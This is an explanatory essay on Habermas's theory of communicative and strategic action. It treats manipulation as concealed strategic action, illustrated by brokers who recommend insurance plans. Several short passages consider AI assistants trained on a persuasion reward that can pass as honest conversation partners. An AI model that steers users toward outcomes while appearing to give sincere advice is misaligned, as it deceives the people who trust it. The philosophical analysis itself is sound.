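# Manipulation as concealed strategic action in Habermas's theory of communication

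## Habermas and the two ways of acting through speech

The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two ways of dealing with other people through speech. A speaker can try to reach an understanding that the hearer is free to reject for reasons, or she can try to influence the hearer's decisions for the sake of her own success. On this account, a speaker manipulates a hearer when she knowingly pursues her own success while appearing to seek an understanding, and the hearer does not realize it. Developers can now train an AI system on a measure of how much it changes people's beliefs or choices, and such a system can present itself as a partner in conversation. Does it manipulate the people it talks to, in Habermas's sense? He drew the distinction for a theory of society, and his terms make little sense apart from the problem he wanted them to solve.

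### Life and project

Habermas grew up in provincial North Rhine-Westphalia, in a family he described as having adapted passively to the Nazi regime. In 1944 the regime sent him to help man the defences on the western front, and soon after the war he learned of the regime's crimes from radio broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he suggested that early surgery for a cleft palate and a childhood struggle to speak fluently may partly explain his interest in communication.

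His 1962 study of the public sphere described how private people in the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century came to discuss the conduct of governments. It also described a decline, in which states, corporations and interest groups later found this public easy to manipulate through public relations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* summarises the argument. His concern with manipulation is therefore older than his theory of speech. He held Max Horkheimer's former chair of philosophy and sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt from 1964 to 1971, and returned to the university from 1983 until he retired in 1994 (Goethe University Frankfurt, 2026). For most of the years between, he directed a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, Bavaria. He died in Starnberg on 14 March 2026, aged 96 (Renn, 2026).

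*The Theory of Communicative Action* came out in German in 1981, at the end of Habermas's decade in Starnberg, in two volumes totaling nearly 1,200 pages. Its translator, Thomas McCarthy, explains its aims in his introduction to the English edition (Habermas (1984), *The Theory of Communicative Action*). Habermas wanted a concept of rationality that does not start from the solitary individual, a concept of society that joins everyday life with large systems such as the economy, and a critical theory of what goes wrong in modern societies, based on both concepts.

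Habermas's first aim was to reply to Max Weber, the sociologist who described the rise of the modern West as a process of rationalisation. Weber ranked actions by how much the actor takes into account. Someone who acts in a purposive-rational way weighs means, ends, values and consequences. Someone who acts on principle leaves out the consequences, someone who acts from emotion also leaves out the values, and someone who acts from habit considers only the means. In *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), a collection that includes the central chapter of the 1981 book, Habermas objects that this scheme judges social action only by how well the actor pursues a purpose. A society could then become more rational only by extending the kind of calculation that firms and administrations practise. Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, Habermas's elders in the Frankfurt School of social theory, had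 tied Enlightenment reason to domination. Habermas answered that this conclusion follows only for someone who mistakes technical control for the whole of reason.

The dispute matters for manipulation because, if reason consists in choosing efficient means, convincing a juror and tricking her differ only as techniques, and the better technique is the one that works. Anyone who thinks that tricking her involves a failure of reason, even when the trick works, needs a second standard of reason. Habermas found a starting point for one in Weber himself. Weber had noticed that people can coordinate their actions either because their interests happen to fit together or because they agree on a norm, but he did not develop the idea.

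### Instrumental, strategic and communicative action

Habermas sorts actions by whether they are oriented towards success or towards reaching understanding, and by whether they are social. Instrumental action is oriented towards success and follows technical rules. We judge it by how efficiently it changes a state of affairs, as when someone mends a bicycle. Strategic action is also oriented towards success, but it follows rules of rational choice, and we judge it by how efficiently the actor influences a rational counterpart's decisions. A seller who opens with a high price acts strategically. In communicative action, people coordinate their plans through acts of reaching understanding. Two parents act communicatively when each explains what the day allows and has the chance to object before they settle who will collect the children.

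The parents have aims too. Readers of Habermas have often missed that actors "oriented towards understanding" still have purposes. He writes that actors who come to an understanding to coordinate their actions "pursue their particular aims", provided they can harmonise their plans on the basis of a shared view of the situation. For this reason Hugh Baxter, in *Basic Concepts in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action*, finds the contrast between success and understanding not very helpful by itself. He emphasises the mechanism that links one person's action to another's, which is consensus in communicative action and influence in strategic action. Habermas uses "influence" to mean a causal effect on the other person that does not depend on the convincing force of reasons.

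A nurse who wants a colleague to take her Friday shift can threaten to report his lateness, offer to work two of his Sundays, or tell him that her father has an operation that day and ask him to stand in. She has the same goal each time and may get the same result. If he gives in to the threat or accepts the offer, he acts on what he stands to lose or gain, and her need for a free Friday plays no part in his decision. When she gives her reason and asks, he can accept it, doubt it, or reply that the request is unfair, and if he agrees, he does so because he accepts what she has said.

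Trying to change someone's mind is therefore not in itself strategic action. A speaker can argue forcefully and still act communicatively, provided that she relies on her reasons to persuade and would accept a reasoned refusal. An assistant's aim to persuade does not by itself determine whether it is manipulative.

Habermas maintains that influencing someone and coming to an understanding with him are distinct types of interaction, not two descriptions of the same interaction. Under suitable conditions, he thinks, participants know intuitively which of the two they are doing. His method, which he calls formal pragmatics, makes such know-how explicit by asking what competent speakers must already take for granted when they talk to one another, leaving aside the psychology of particular speakers. Baxter doubts that the two types are so cleanly separate, and argues that Habermas leans towards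 polar oppositions that he cannot sustain.

Habermas also tends to describe strategic actors as egocentric and as cooperating only while it benefits them. Several critics, including Joseph Heath and Uwe Steinhoff, object that people can act strategically for others and in stable cooperation. They are right, and the distinction between strategic and communicative action still holds. A campaigner who frightens people into getting vaccinated may want nothing for himself, but he steers them when he could have tried to convince them. So we can ask how an AI system gets its users to agree without first finding a selfish interest in it.

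### Validity claims, discourse and the lifeworld

Communicative action works through what Habermas calls validity claims. A speaker claims that what she says or presupposes is true, that saying it is right in the circumstances, and that she sincerely means it. Usually she makes one of these claims openly and leaves the others in the background. She openly claims truth when she asserts a fact, rightness when she makes a promise or a request, and sincerity when she confesses something. Baxter gives an example in which all three claims can be challenged. At a party for a colleague's new book, a guest remarks that its argument depends on five factual errors. Another guest can deny that they are errors, object that a celebration is no place for such a remark even if it is correct, or suggest that jealousy prompted it.

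A speaker redeems a validity claim by making good on it when someone challenges it. She can redeem claims to truth and rightness by giving reasons. She cannot prove by argument that she is sincere, so others have to see whether her conduct bears it out. Habermas built his theory of speech acts on this basis, and its core is an explanation of why an accepted claim binds both parties afterwards.

Baxter observes that a person who asks for a glass of water presupposes, rather than claims, that water is within reach. He proposes a weaker version of the scheme, in which a hearer can in principle challenge any utterance in each of the three ways, and thinks it is enough for Habermas's purposes. It is less certain that there are exactly three ways. Andreas Dorschel pointed out that a hearer may also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,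 Habermas's defence of the number begs the question. For the analysis of manipulation, the exact number matters less than the hearer's standing to say no and ask for a justification.

If the nurse's colleague replies that the ward always expects people without children to give up their weekends, he contests a claim to rightness. According to Maeve Cooke, who edited Habermas's essays on language, the two can then turn to strategic means, break off, or go on talking at a more reflective level and test the disputed claim by argument. Habermas calls this last option discourse, and a ward meeting that debates whether the rota is fair is a modest example. He holds that people who enter into discourse cannot avoid supposing that they share the aim of agreement, that only the better argument exerts any force, that they have excluded no competent person, and that nobody is knowingly suppressing a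 relevant argument. Real meetings satisfy these suppositions approximately at best. Habermas at first called them the conditions of an "ideal speech situation", but later came to think that the phrase misled people into picturing a state of affairs that actual debates should approach.

Most talk never gets that far, because speakers already share so much knowledge. The colleague does not need to be told what a shift is, or why a father's operation counts as a reason for missing one. Habermas calls this shared knowledge, which people acquire with their culture and upbringing, the lifeworld. He also uses the word for areas of society where people coordinate mainly by understanding one another, such as family life and civil society.

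### Austin's three acts

Habermas drew on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin to distinguish the two orientations in speech. Austin separated three acts that a speaker may perform with one utterance. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain content. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as asserting, promising or warning. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about in the hearer by saying it.

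An example sentence from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates all three. Someone tells a friend who is about to set off by car that it is snowy in Chicago. Her statement about the weather is the locutionary act, and the warning she gives by making it is the illocutionary act. If the warning annoys him or makes him grateful, she has produced a perlocutionary effect. The friend can tell from the utterance and its setting that it is a warning, but neither the words nor the warning determines his reaction, which depends on him and the occasion.

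Habermas ties communicative action to illocutionary aims and counts the pursuit of perlocutionary effects as strategic. Many of his critics think this distorts Austin's terms.

### What a conversational language model is

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program first trained to predict text. Its developers take a very large body of writing and adjust the many values in a mathematical function until it gives a high probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. The program writes by repeatedly picking a probable next piece and adding it to the text. At this stage it will continue many kinds of text, such as a recipe or an argument, and has no consistent way of answering people. The developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller collection of sample conversations in which an assistant replies to a user, so that it continues a user's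 message with that kind of reply. Often they add reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each of the model's replies a number, the reward, and further tuning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward may reflect which reply human raters preferred, or whether a sum came out right. In a persuasion-optimised system, it reflects how far people's beliefs or choices moved. Such a reward counts changing someone's mind with good reasons and changing it with flattery as equal successes, unless the developers add a way to distinguish them.

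### The legitimate place of strategic action

Habermas does not condemn strategic action as such, because modern societies could not manage without it. People cannot talk through every transaction until they agree on its merits. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes markets and bureaucracies as settings in which the law, within limits, relaxes the demand for consensus and lets money and institutional power coordinate what people do. Two people haggling over a used car, for example, need not agree on what it is worth. Each knows that the other wants a good price, so this is open strategic action and neither has grounds to feel deceived.

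In his social theory, Habermas criticises the spread of money and power into areas of life that depend on understanding, for instance when market strategies come to govern universities. He calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld. In his theory of speech, he criticises concealment, where one party acts strategically while the other believes the exchange is communicative action.

On these terms, a program that bargains over a car on the dealer's behalf would be no more objectionable than a human salesman doing the same, if the buyer knows that this is its job. The harder case is an assistant whose developers have trained it to make sales, when the buyer asks it which car would suit her as she might ask a knowledgeable friend.

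## How a speech act binds its hearer

A buyer who asks a knowledgeable friend which car would suit her will often act on his answer without checking it. He has no authority over her and will not punish her for ignoring him, but once she accepts his advice, she looks at that car and not the others. Manipulators depend on this kind of effect, and Habermas had to explain it. He thought social order rests largely on agreements that people reach by talking, and such agreements can do little to support it unless they affect what people do next.

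### Offers and answers

Habermas treats an utterance as an offer that the hearer can accept or decline. To keep the analysis simple, he considers one utterance and one affirmative reply at a time and assumes that the speaker means literally what she says. His examples are a promise to come round tomorrow, a request to stop smoking, a confession that the speaker finds the hearer's actions loathsome, and a prediction that rain will spoil the holiday. In each case the hearer has to understand the utterance, accept or reject it, and act accordingly if he accepts. Understanding alone does not commit him to anything, since he can understand the forecast and still reject it.

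When a hearer says yes, both sides take on obligations, though not equal ones. After the promise, the speaker has to turn up, and the hearer can arrange his day around her visit. After the request, the hearer has to put out his cigarette. The confession commits the speaker to behave like someone who feels that way. The prediction requires no particular action, but both parties have undertaken not to make plans that contradict it, so a couple who have agreed that it will rain cannot book a campsite the next day as if they had not. Saying no brings an obligation too, since a hearer who contests a validity claim has to criticise it, and the speaker can then answer the criticism. Habermas's translators speak of the "binding and bonding" effect of speech acts.

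Some speech acts bind their hearers through an institution. When someone baptises a child, places a bet or appoints an officer, established rules determine what follows. Other speech acts work because the speaker can punish or reward the hearer, as when a robber demands a wallet. Most talk relies on neither. A friend who recommends a car holds no office and cannot punish or reward the hearer, so Habermas looks for the source of the binding effect in the reasons a speaker could give.

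### What a hearer has to know

Habermas starts from the claim that "we understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable." For example, when a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking before the plane lands, the passenger understands her only if he knows what would count as complying and what could entitle her to say it. If he resists, she will first cite the regulations, not the penalty for breaking them. If he doubts the regulations, he can ask whether the airline adopted them lawfully, or whether they are justified even if it did.

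Maeve Cooke, in her introduction to Habermas's essays, uses a similar case to explain how much the hearer must know. A flight attendant asks a passenger to stop smoking. The passenger has to know the kinds of reasons she could offer, for example that smoke bothers other people or that the airline forbids it, and how she might use them to answer an objection. If she replied that it was raining outside, or that there are no snakes in Ireland, he would no longer know what she was talking about. He need not know which reason she has in mind, or whether it is a good one.

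Habermas defines "acceptable" from the standpoint of a participant in the conversation, who has to decide whether the speaker's claim deserves agreement. An observer could count how many passengers obey, but that would not settle whether the instruction was acceptable.

The thesis that understanding depends on acceptability is open to doubt, because people seem to understand many things they could not justify. Habermas adapted it from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. An older view held that to understand a sentence is to know what would have to be the case for it to be true. Dummett objected that for many sentences, such as those about inaccessible times and places or about what would have happened if things had gone differently, nobody has a way to find out whether those conditions hold. He proposed that understanding a statement consists in being able to recognise what would establish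 it. Habermas extended the idea to requests, promises and confessions. He also took from Dummett the point that grounds are rarely conclusive, so anyone who makes an assertion risks being proved wrong.

In 1996, replying to the German philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach, Habermas conceded part of the objection. He accepted that some uses of language have a meaning that does not depend on anyone's accepting them. A person working out alone what will follow from a plan needs to know only what would make the plan succeed. Someone who uses a sentence purely to represent a fact, with no listener in mind, needs to know only what would make it true. Habermas regards these as special cases that people arrive at by abstracting from conversation, and he maintains the thesis for utterances addressed to someone.

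Habermas holds that to understand a claim, a hearer must know what reasons would support it, which is a demanding condition. A driver can understand her mechanic when he says the gearbox is failing, though she has only a vague idea of the evidence. Habermas can allow for this, since he asks only that she know what kind of thing would count as evidence, such as a noise, worn metal or a test reading. But then she can understand and accept what the mechanic says without being able to judge any of the reasons he might give. Anyone who consults an expert is in this position and has to rely on the expert's willingness to give honest reasons.

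### The speaker's warranty

According to Habermas, the hearer relies on a warranty. In making a claim, the speaker undertakes to redeem it if the hearer challenges her, and this undertaking moves him to accept it. On this account, the binding effect comes from the warranty and does not depend on whether the claim is valid. A hearer who accepts a false statement in good faith plans around it just as he would around a true one. He also need not hear any reasons first, because he trusts that the speaker could give them if he asked, much as customers trust a shop's guarantee they have never used.

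In his 1976 essay *What Is Universal Pragmatics?*, Habermas had already listed some of the obligations a speaker takes on. Someone who makes an assertion has to drop it when it proves false. Someone who asks a question has to regard it as settled when she gets a satisfactory answer, and someone who gives advice has to follow it herself when she is in the hearer's situation. So the friend who recommends a car commits himself, among other things, to the claim that he would choose it if he had the buyer's needs and money. An AI assistant will never need a car, and whether it can give a warranty at all is a separate question.

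The speaker's warranty depends on which claim she puts in the foreground. If she claims that something is true, she must give grounds, and can begin by pointing to the experience from which she knows it. If she claims that a request or an instruction is right, she must justify it, and can begin by naming the norm that permits it. A hearer who is still not satisfied can move either dispute into discourse. In a dispute about truth, the parties go on testing the same claim, but in a dispute about rightness, they turn to the norm behind the request or instruction. A speaker who claims to be sincere must back this up with consistent conduct.

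Yet people seldom call for any of this. According to Barbara Fultner's introduction to Habermas (2001), a volume of early lectures, while a conversation runs smoothly the parties take each other's statements as true and each other's conduct as proper, and do not doubt each other's sincerity. They also suppose that each could justify what he or she says. The hearer's acceptance may therefore seem to have little to do with reasons and to come from habit, affection or deference to a confident voice.

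In the 1976 essay, Habermas asked what could move the hearer if the force of a speech act is to be more than "merely suggestive influence". He answered that recognising a claim need not be irrational, because the hearer can test it. McCarthy, introducing Habermas's 1981 book, adds that people can also settle disputed claims by appealing to authority or tradition, or by brute force, but that Habermas builds his idea of rationality on the one method that uses reasons.

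This answers the objection only in part, because the hearer's ability to test a claim does not explain why he accepted it. The car buyer may trust her friend because he is charming, and her yes will sound the same as if she had weighed his record. The theory supports only the narrower claim that her trust is well placed if he would give her honest reasons when asked. That is a fact about him, and she will probably never check it. A manipulator gets the trust due to a speaker who would answer honestly, though he is prepared to give whatever answer will persuade her.

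### A glass of water

Habermas illustrates the three kinds of challenge with a professor who asks a student in her seminar to bring her a glass of water. If the student takes this as a bare order, he considers only what will happen if he disobeys. If he takes it as a request from someone seeking his agreement, he can refuse on any of the three grounds.

The student can contest the rightness of the request by telling the teacher that she shouldn't treat him like one of her employees. She might answer that she would have asked whoever sat nearest the door. If he still objects, they will soon be discussing what a teacher may ask of students in general.

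He can object that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends. This contests the truth of something her request presupposes. They can settle this easily. She may know of a kitchen next door, and he can go and look.

The student can also say that she only wants to show him up in front of the others. This challenges her sincerity, and it is harder to answer than the other refusals. She can assure him that she is thirsty, but he has just said that he does not believe her. Drinking the water would not clear her either, because she might be thirsty and still enjoy making him fetch it. He is in effect accusing her of manipulation, of using an apparently ordinary request to humiliate him. The accusation could be true even if the request were quite proper, with a tap just across the corridor.

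Several critics denied that every utterance raises all three claims. Habermas answers the objection that only assertions claim truth by saying that every other speech act takes some facts for granted. Even "hello" presupposes that someone is there for whom things can go well or badly. He answers the objection that plain reports have nothing to do with rightness by saying that a report can be out of place, a confession embarrassing and a disclosure hurtful. These replies show that a hearer can find grounds for each kind of complaint in almost anything one says, but not that the speaker has raised all three claims, so they support Baxter's weaker version of the scheme better than Habermas's own.

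In the 1970s Habermas also counted intelligibility as a fourth claim, but he then made it a precondition of the other three, since a hearer has to understand an utterance before accepting or rejecting it. He declined to add relevance, which the philosopher Paul Grice had listed among the expectations that govern conversation. Habermas argues that a hearer judges relevance over a whole stretch of talk and so cannot accept or reject it in a single utterance, and that at some social gatherings people are almost obliged to repeat themselves.

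Habermas also objected to how the philosopher Anton Leist had restated the thesis. In Leist's version, speakers are required to speak intelligibly and truthfully, and to regard what they say as true and as right. Habermas disliked "required" because it made the claims sound like moral duties. He preferred to speak of general conditions without which people cannot reach an agreement by talking. On this reading, the professor who humiliates her student may well do wrong, but Habermas's theory of speech explains why her student's yes would not amount to an agreement between them.

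### Sincerity and its proof

Some critics have doubted that sincerity is a separate claim. A person who sincerely asserts something thinks it is true, so expecting her to be sincere seems to be no more than expecting her to try to tell the truth. Habermas replies that a murderer may confess sincerely but be mistaken about what happened, or lie about what he knows and accidentally say something true. A judge with enough evidence could therefore assess the truth of a confession separately from its sincerity.

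The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat pressed the doubt with sentences about pain. A man who says "I am in pain" speaks truly whenever someone else could truly say of him "he is in pain", so a single claim to truth seems to cover both sentences. Habermas replies by comparing what the speakers do. A man who falsely confesses that he has been in pain for days is deceiving his hearer, while a friend who reports the same thing about him may just be mistaken. This reply works well for pain, because people are hardly ever mistaken about their own, but less well for jealousy or resentment, where a person can misreport her feelings without meaning to deceive anyone.

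A more basic problem, which Heath (1998) points out in *What is a Validity Claim?*, is that Habermas had never defined a validity claim precisely. He had said only that truth is one kind and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. Heath argues that the analogy holds only if rightness and sincerity share at least two features of truth. Each must be the central notion in explaining what some class of speech acts means, and each must be the designated value of a suitable logic, the property that good reasoning carries over from premises to conclusion. Sincerity does not obviously meet the second condition. A person can sincerely assert two premises and sincerely deny what follows from them, because she has never put them together. Fultner mentions a rival, the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who avoids the problem. Like Habermas, Brandom explains meaning through the giving and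 asking of reasons, but he takes assertion as basic and does not divide validity claims into irreducible types.

Sincerity may therefore belong in a different category from truth and rightness, but a theory of manipulation still needs it because the other warranties depend on it. In the 1976 essay, Habermas distinguishes what a speaker commits herself to from whether she does so sincerely, and he makes sincerity a condition of all action oriented towards understanding. If the mechanic offers to show his customer the worn parts but means to show her parts from another car, his offer gives her nothing to rely on, even though an honest mechanic would use the same words.

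Habermas contrasts sincerity with the circumstances that a speech act presupposes. A hearer can establish whether there is a tap nearby by looking or asking, but he can only test whether a speaker has really committed herself. Beforehand, he can have at most some indication that she would pass the test. When she expresses a feeling or an intention, she lets him know which later actions would be inconsistent with it, and he can then watch for them. Suppose a man tells a colleague that he bears her no grudge for getting the post he wanted. She can better judge whether he is sincere once she sees whether he still invites her to meetings and passes on what she needs to know.

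She can ask him for grounds or a justification before she says yes, but she has to decide how to treat him before she can see how he later behaves. By the time he leaves her out of a meeting, she may have told him her plans and recommended him for something. His past conduct helps if she has known him for years, but very little if they met last week.

Consistent conduct is not always good evidence either. Someone who means to deceive has reason to behave consistently as long as the deception benefits him, so the hearer can learn something from his conduct only when honesty would have been against his interest. Many dealings end before that happens. If the friend who recommended the car took a commission from the dealer, and the car runs well, the buyer may never have a reason to ask about it.

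## How strategic action passes for sincere talk

If the friend recommended the car to earn a commission from a dealer, the buyer was mistaken about what kind of conversation she was having, even if everything he told her was true. Habermas accounted for such cases by dividing strategic action according to who knows that it is strategic.

### Who knows what is going on

In open strategic action, everyone involved knows that the action is strategic. Habermas's recurring example is a bank robber who points a gun at a cashier and tells her to hand over the money. Both know that he claims no right to it. Her fear of being shot replaces the reasons that would support an ordinary request. She can still refuse, but Habermas points out that someone who defies a threat disputes only whether it can work. The cashier might say that the till is empty or that the gun is a toy.

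In concealed strategic action, at least one party does not know that the interaction is strategic. Habermas calls it manipulation if the strategic party knows what he is doing. If that party has deceived himself too, and thinks he is seeking an understanding, Habermas calls it systematically distorted communication, an idea that goes back to his early work on psychoanalysis.

Habermas gave his most exact definition of manipulation in "A Reply to My Critics" (1982), quoted in Gross's *Systematically Distorted Communication* (2010). The manipulator deceives the other party about the "non-fulfillment of the conditions of communicative action which he or she apparently accepted". Anyone who seeks agreement takes on these conditions, such as being ready to give honest reasons and to accept a refusal. The manipulator hides that he is not meeting them, so he deceives the other party about his own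 part in the conversation, whatever else he may deceive her about.

Poker shows why the words "apparently accepted" matter. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand is trying to deceive the others, but he has never led them to believe that his bets are honest reports. Habermas permits intentions to deceive in strategic action, and a bluff among people who all expect bluffing is still open strategic action. The players can hide their cards as long as their strategic orientation is open.

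### An aim that would fail if avowed

Habermas uses a request for money to explain how concealment works. A man asks a woman to give some money to a third person, Y. She agrees and hands it over, which pleases Y's wife. If the man had said from the start that he hoped to please Y's wife, the outcome would have been the same. But suppose he wants Y to use the money to prepare a burglary, and he expects the woman to disapprove. He then has to hide this aim, because she would refuse if he declared it.

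The contrast yields a test, which we can call the avowal test. A speaker is probably engaged in concealed strategic action if announcing her aim at the outset would make her plan fail.

The man's request must succeed completely as an ordinary request, so the woman must understand it and accept it as one that a friend may make of another. He hides the burglary from her, and he can bring it about only because she has accepted the request. Habermas gives other examples with the same structure. A commander orders an attack to send his own troops into a trap, a man proposes a $3,000 bet to embarrass someone, and a host tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure. An honest commander or host could use the same words, so listening more closely would not help the soldiers or the guest.

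If the woman finds out about the burglary, the man can no longer rely on his request. Habermas has him add that if she refuses, he will tell the police how deeply she is already involved. He is still asking for the same money, but he has moved into open strategic action. She can now answer that he has nothing to use against her, whereas before she could have said that he had no right to ask. Concealed strategic action fails when it is discovered, and the actor then has to give up or openly threaten, bribe or bargain.

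Honest speakers also know that others may suspect them. Someone who mentions a vacancy at another firm may notice that his colleague has taken it as a hint to leave. Habermas observes that such a speaker will explain himself, deny that he meant this, and apologise if necessary, because otherwise the hearer will feel deceived and start to act strategically in turn.

Only someone who knows the speaker's aim can apply the avowal test. The speaker can, and so can an investigator who has read her emails, but the hearer usually cannot. This is awkward for Habermas's claim that, under "suitable conditions," participants know intuitively whether they are engaged in strategic or communicative action. In manipulation only the manipulator knows, so successful deception presumably does not meet those conditions.

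The test also has a gap, which Habermas exposed when he revised his account in 1986. He had earlier treated nearly every further effect that a speaker intends as a sign of concealed strategic action. He now limited this to effects that come about only if the speaker does not declare them, or that she produces through speech acts that merely pretend to be valid. Lies belong to the second group, but a manipulator who relies on keeping his aim undeclared need not lie.

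### Four people recommend the same plan

Suppose a self-employed woman with a bad back needs health insurance, and four people each tell her about the same plan, "This insurance plan suits you best."

| Who says it | What the speaker is doing | Who is mistaken about it |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Communicative action | Nobody |
| A broker openly on commission | Open strategic action | Nobody |
| A broker who hides the commission | Manipulation | The buyer |
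| A broker who has come to believe the pitch | Systematically distorted communication | The buyer and the broker |

The friend has compared several plans because he wants her to have decent cover. He wants her to take his advice, and he can tell her so without undermining that aim. If she replies that she hardly ever sees a doctor and would rather pay less, he has to reconsider. If he is mistaken about the plan, his claim is false and his advice is bad, but he has still acted communicatively.

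The open broker first says that the insurer pays him for every policy he sells. The customer then hears his claim that the plan covers her back much as she would hear a car dealer praise a car. According to Habermas, a hearer in this position can no longer take a claim as something the speaker vouches for, and has to judge indirectly whether to believe it. She might reason that he would not risk a complaint to the regulator, so the plan probably does cover her back, and then look up the alternatives herself.

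But the open broker may not belong in this cell. In 1996 Habermas introduced weak communicative action, in which people do not share goals or justify them to one another, but do expect each other to say what is true and to mean it. A broker who declares his interest and then answers every question honestly fits that description. He acts strategically only if the buyer has to expect bluffing and half-answers, as she would when haggling. So disclosing the commission does not settle whether he is acting strategically, and the effect of openly declared persuasion needs separate treatment.

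The third broker calls himself an independent adviser. He asks about her work and her back, and recommends the plan because it pays him twice as much as any other. He tells her, truthfully, that it covers physiotherapy, that it settles most claims within ten days, and that many of his self-employed clients have it. Even if the plan is the best one for her and he believes it is, so that he says nothing false and nothing he doesn't believe, he is still manipulating her, because he would have recommended it even if it weren't. She thinks that he chose it because it suits her and that he would tell her if something better came along. He doesn't need to lie unless she asks how he earns his money, and then he has to lie, change the subject or admit the truth. If he had begun by saying "I recommend the plan that pays me most", she would have gone elsewhere, or at least checked.

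Hiding a commission does not by itself make someone a manipulator. A broker might keep quiet about his fee out of embarrassment and still recommend a cheaper plan whenever it suited the client better. He conceals a fact the client would like to know, but not his orientation, and her trust in his judgement is well placed.

The fourth broker once thought about the commission. After the insurer's training days and hundreds of pitches, he now believes in the plan so firmly that he has sold it to his sister. He passes the avowal test because, if asked what he is trying to do, he will sincerely say that he is trying to get people properly insured. The test therefore detects manipulation but misses systematically distorted communication. The fourth broker's self-deception shows in how he treats objections, since he finds something wrong with every better plan that appears. Gross discusses a similar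 case, in which drug companies' promotions bias American doctors' prescribing although the doctors believe they prescribe on the merits. Such self-deception is hard to tell from an honest mistake, and Habermas's account of it raises further difficulties.

Real brokers tend to care about both the commission and the client. In *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, Plot (2009) quotes two critics who thought that Habermas could not describe such people. Johannes Berger complained that Habermas's scheme makes every action either strategic or communicative, never both. Hans Joas thought that every social activity has aspects of both. Plot's own example is democratic politics. A candidate wins power only by reaching an understanding with a majority, so understanding is both her end and her means.

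Habermas allows that a person can give honest advice to one listener while also meaning to impress another who overhears it. But he holds that nobody can use one speech act both to reach an agreement with a hearer and to exert a causal influence on that same hearer. One way to defend him is to ask what the broker would do if his interest and the client's conflicted. If the plan stopped suiting her and he went on recommending it, he was recommending it for the commission all along. This test settles many cases, but not that of a broker whose commission only makes him a little less thorough in looking for alternatives, and there are probably a great many such brokers. Berger and Joas are right that the four cells mark out clear cases and that much advice falls between them.

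### Where the wrong lies

The woman with the bad back has lost nothing, since she has the plan she needed, and she has no false beliefs about it. If the third broker wronged her, the wrong must lie in how he got her to agree.

Part of what makes the broker manipulative is his attitude to his client. Habermas says that people who act purposively towards one another meet as objects or opponents, while a speaker and hearer who seek agreement meet in the second person, as "you". The broker treats his client's yes as a result to bring about, like getting a stiff door to open. But the robber takes the same attitude to the cashier, and he does not manipulate her. The broker differs from the robber because he exploits a presupposition that he and his client appear to share. People who ask for advice suppose that the adviser will answer honestly, and the broker needs his client to suppose this while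 he himself has dropped it. She lowers her guard because she thinks he has accepted the same terms.

The self-deceived broker also exploits her trust, but unknowingly. Habermas's definition explains why her agreement is still defective, but it doesn't settle how much he is to blame.

In 1986 Habermas put less weight on attitudes and wrote that communicative and strategic action differ primarily in their structure. Someone who seeks an agreement cannot produce it alone, because it depends on the other person's free assent to a claim she could have rejected. The manipulator escapes this constraint while appearing to be under it. We can therefore look for manipulation in how a speaker responds to a good objection, without guessing at his state of mind. The test by attitude and the test by structure usually agree, since someone who regards a client as an obstacle will not let her objections change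 his recommendation.

Habermas's theory shows only that the two reached no agreement, as with the professor who humiliates her student. To conclude that the broker acted wrongly, we need a further premise, such as that we owe it to people to let them judge for themselves. Many writers on manipulation add a similar premise. The American philosopher Robert Noggle calls manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it.

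### Other definitions of manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, survey several definitions of manipulation from outside Habermas's tradition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Like Habermas, they require intention and concealment, but they think the manipulator hides the influence itself. A supermarket that puts sweets at the eye level of small children can manipulate parents in this sense without saying anything. Habermas has little to say about this case, because the display raises no validity claims and nobody takes it for a partner in conversation.

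Habermas's account does better with the third broker, who sounds honest and exploits no bias or moment of panic. The buyer reasonably trusts an adviser who has told her the truth, and her trust is a vulnerability only if the word covers every case in which people rely on each other.

The definition El-Sayed and colleagues adopt for AI systems differs more sharply. They call a system's output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The speaker's aims do not matter, which makes the definition easier to apply to a program, whose aims are hard to establish. Under this definition, the truthful broker is not manipulative unless his silence about his motive counts as misrepresenting information.

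The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be concealed, arguing, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, that there are counterexamples to it. On his view, a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person the reasons that bear on her decision. This is close to Habermas's strategic orientation without the concealment. Klenk would count the third broker as a manipulator because the broker would use the same pitch whether or not it brought out good reasons. The robber would probably not count, since a pointed gun shows the cashier a very good reason to hand over the money. Klenk's view is simpler and covers cases that Habermas has to leave out. But Habermas can explain why a hearer who would be on her guard with a salesman relaxes with an adviser, which Klenk's definition does not mention.

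Noggle's own definition, from 1996, holds that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator himself thinks they should meet. For example, a colleague manipulates the boss by talking up the risks of a new project until she is more afraid than the colleague thinks she should be. By this standard, the truthful broker manipulates the buyer only because he lets her believe he is impartial when he knows he is not. The broker who believes his own pitch does not manipulate her, because he thinks the confidence he inspires is justified. Habermas also concludes that this second broker is not a manipulator, but for different reasons.

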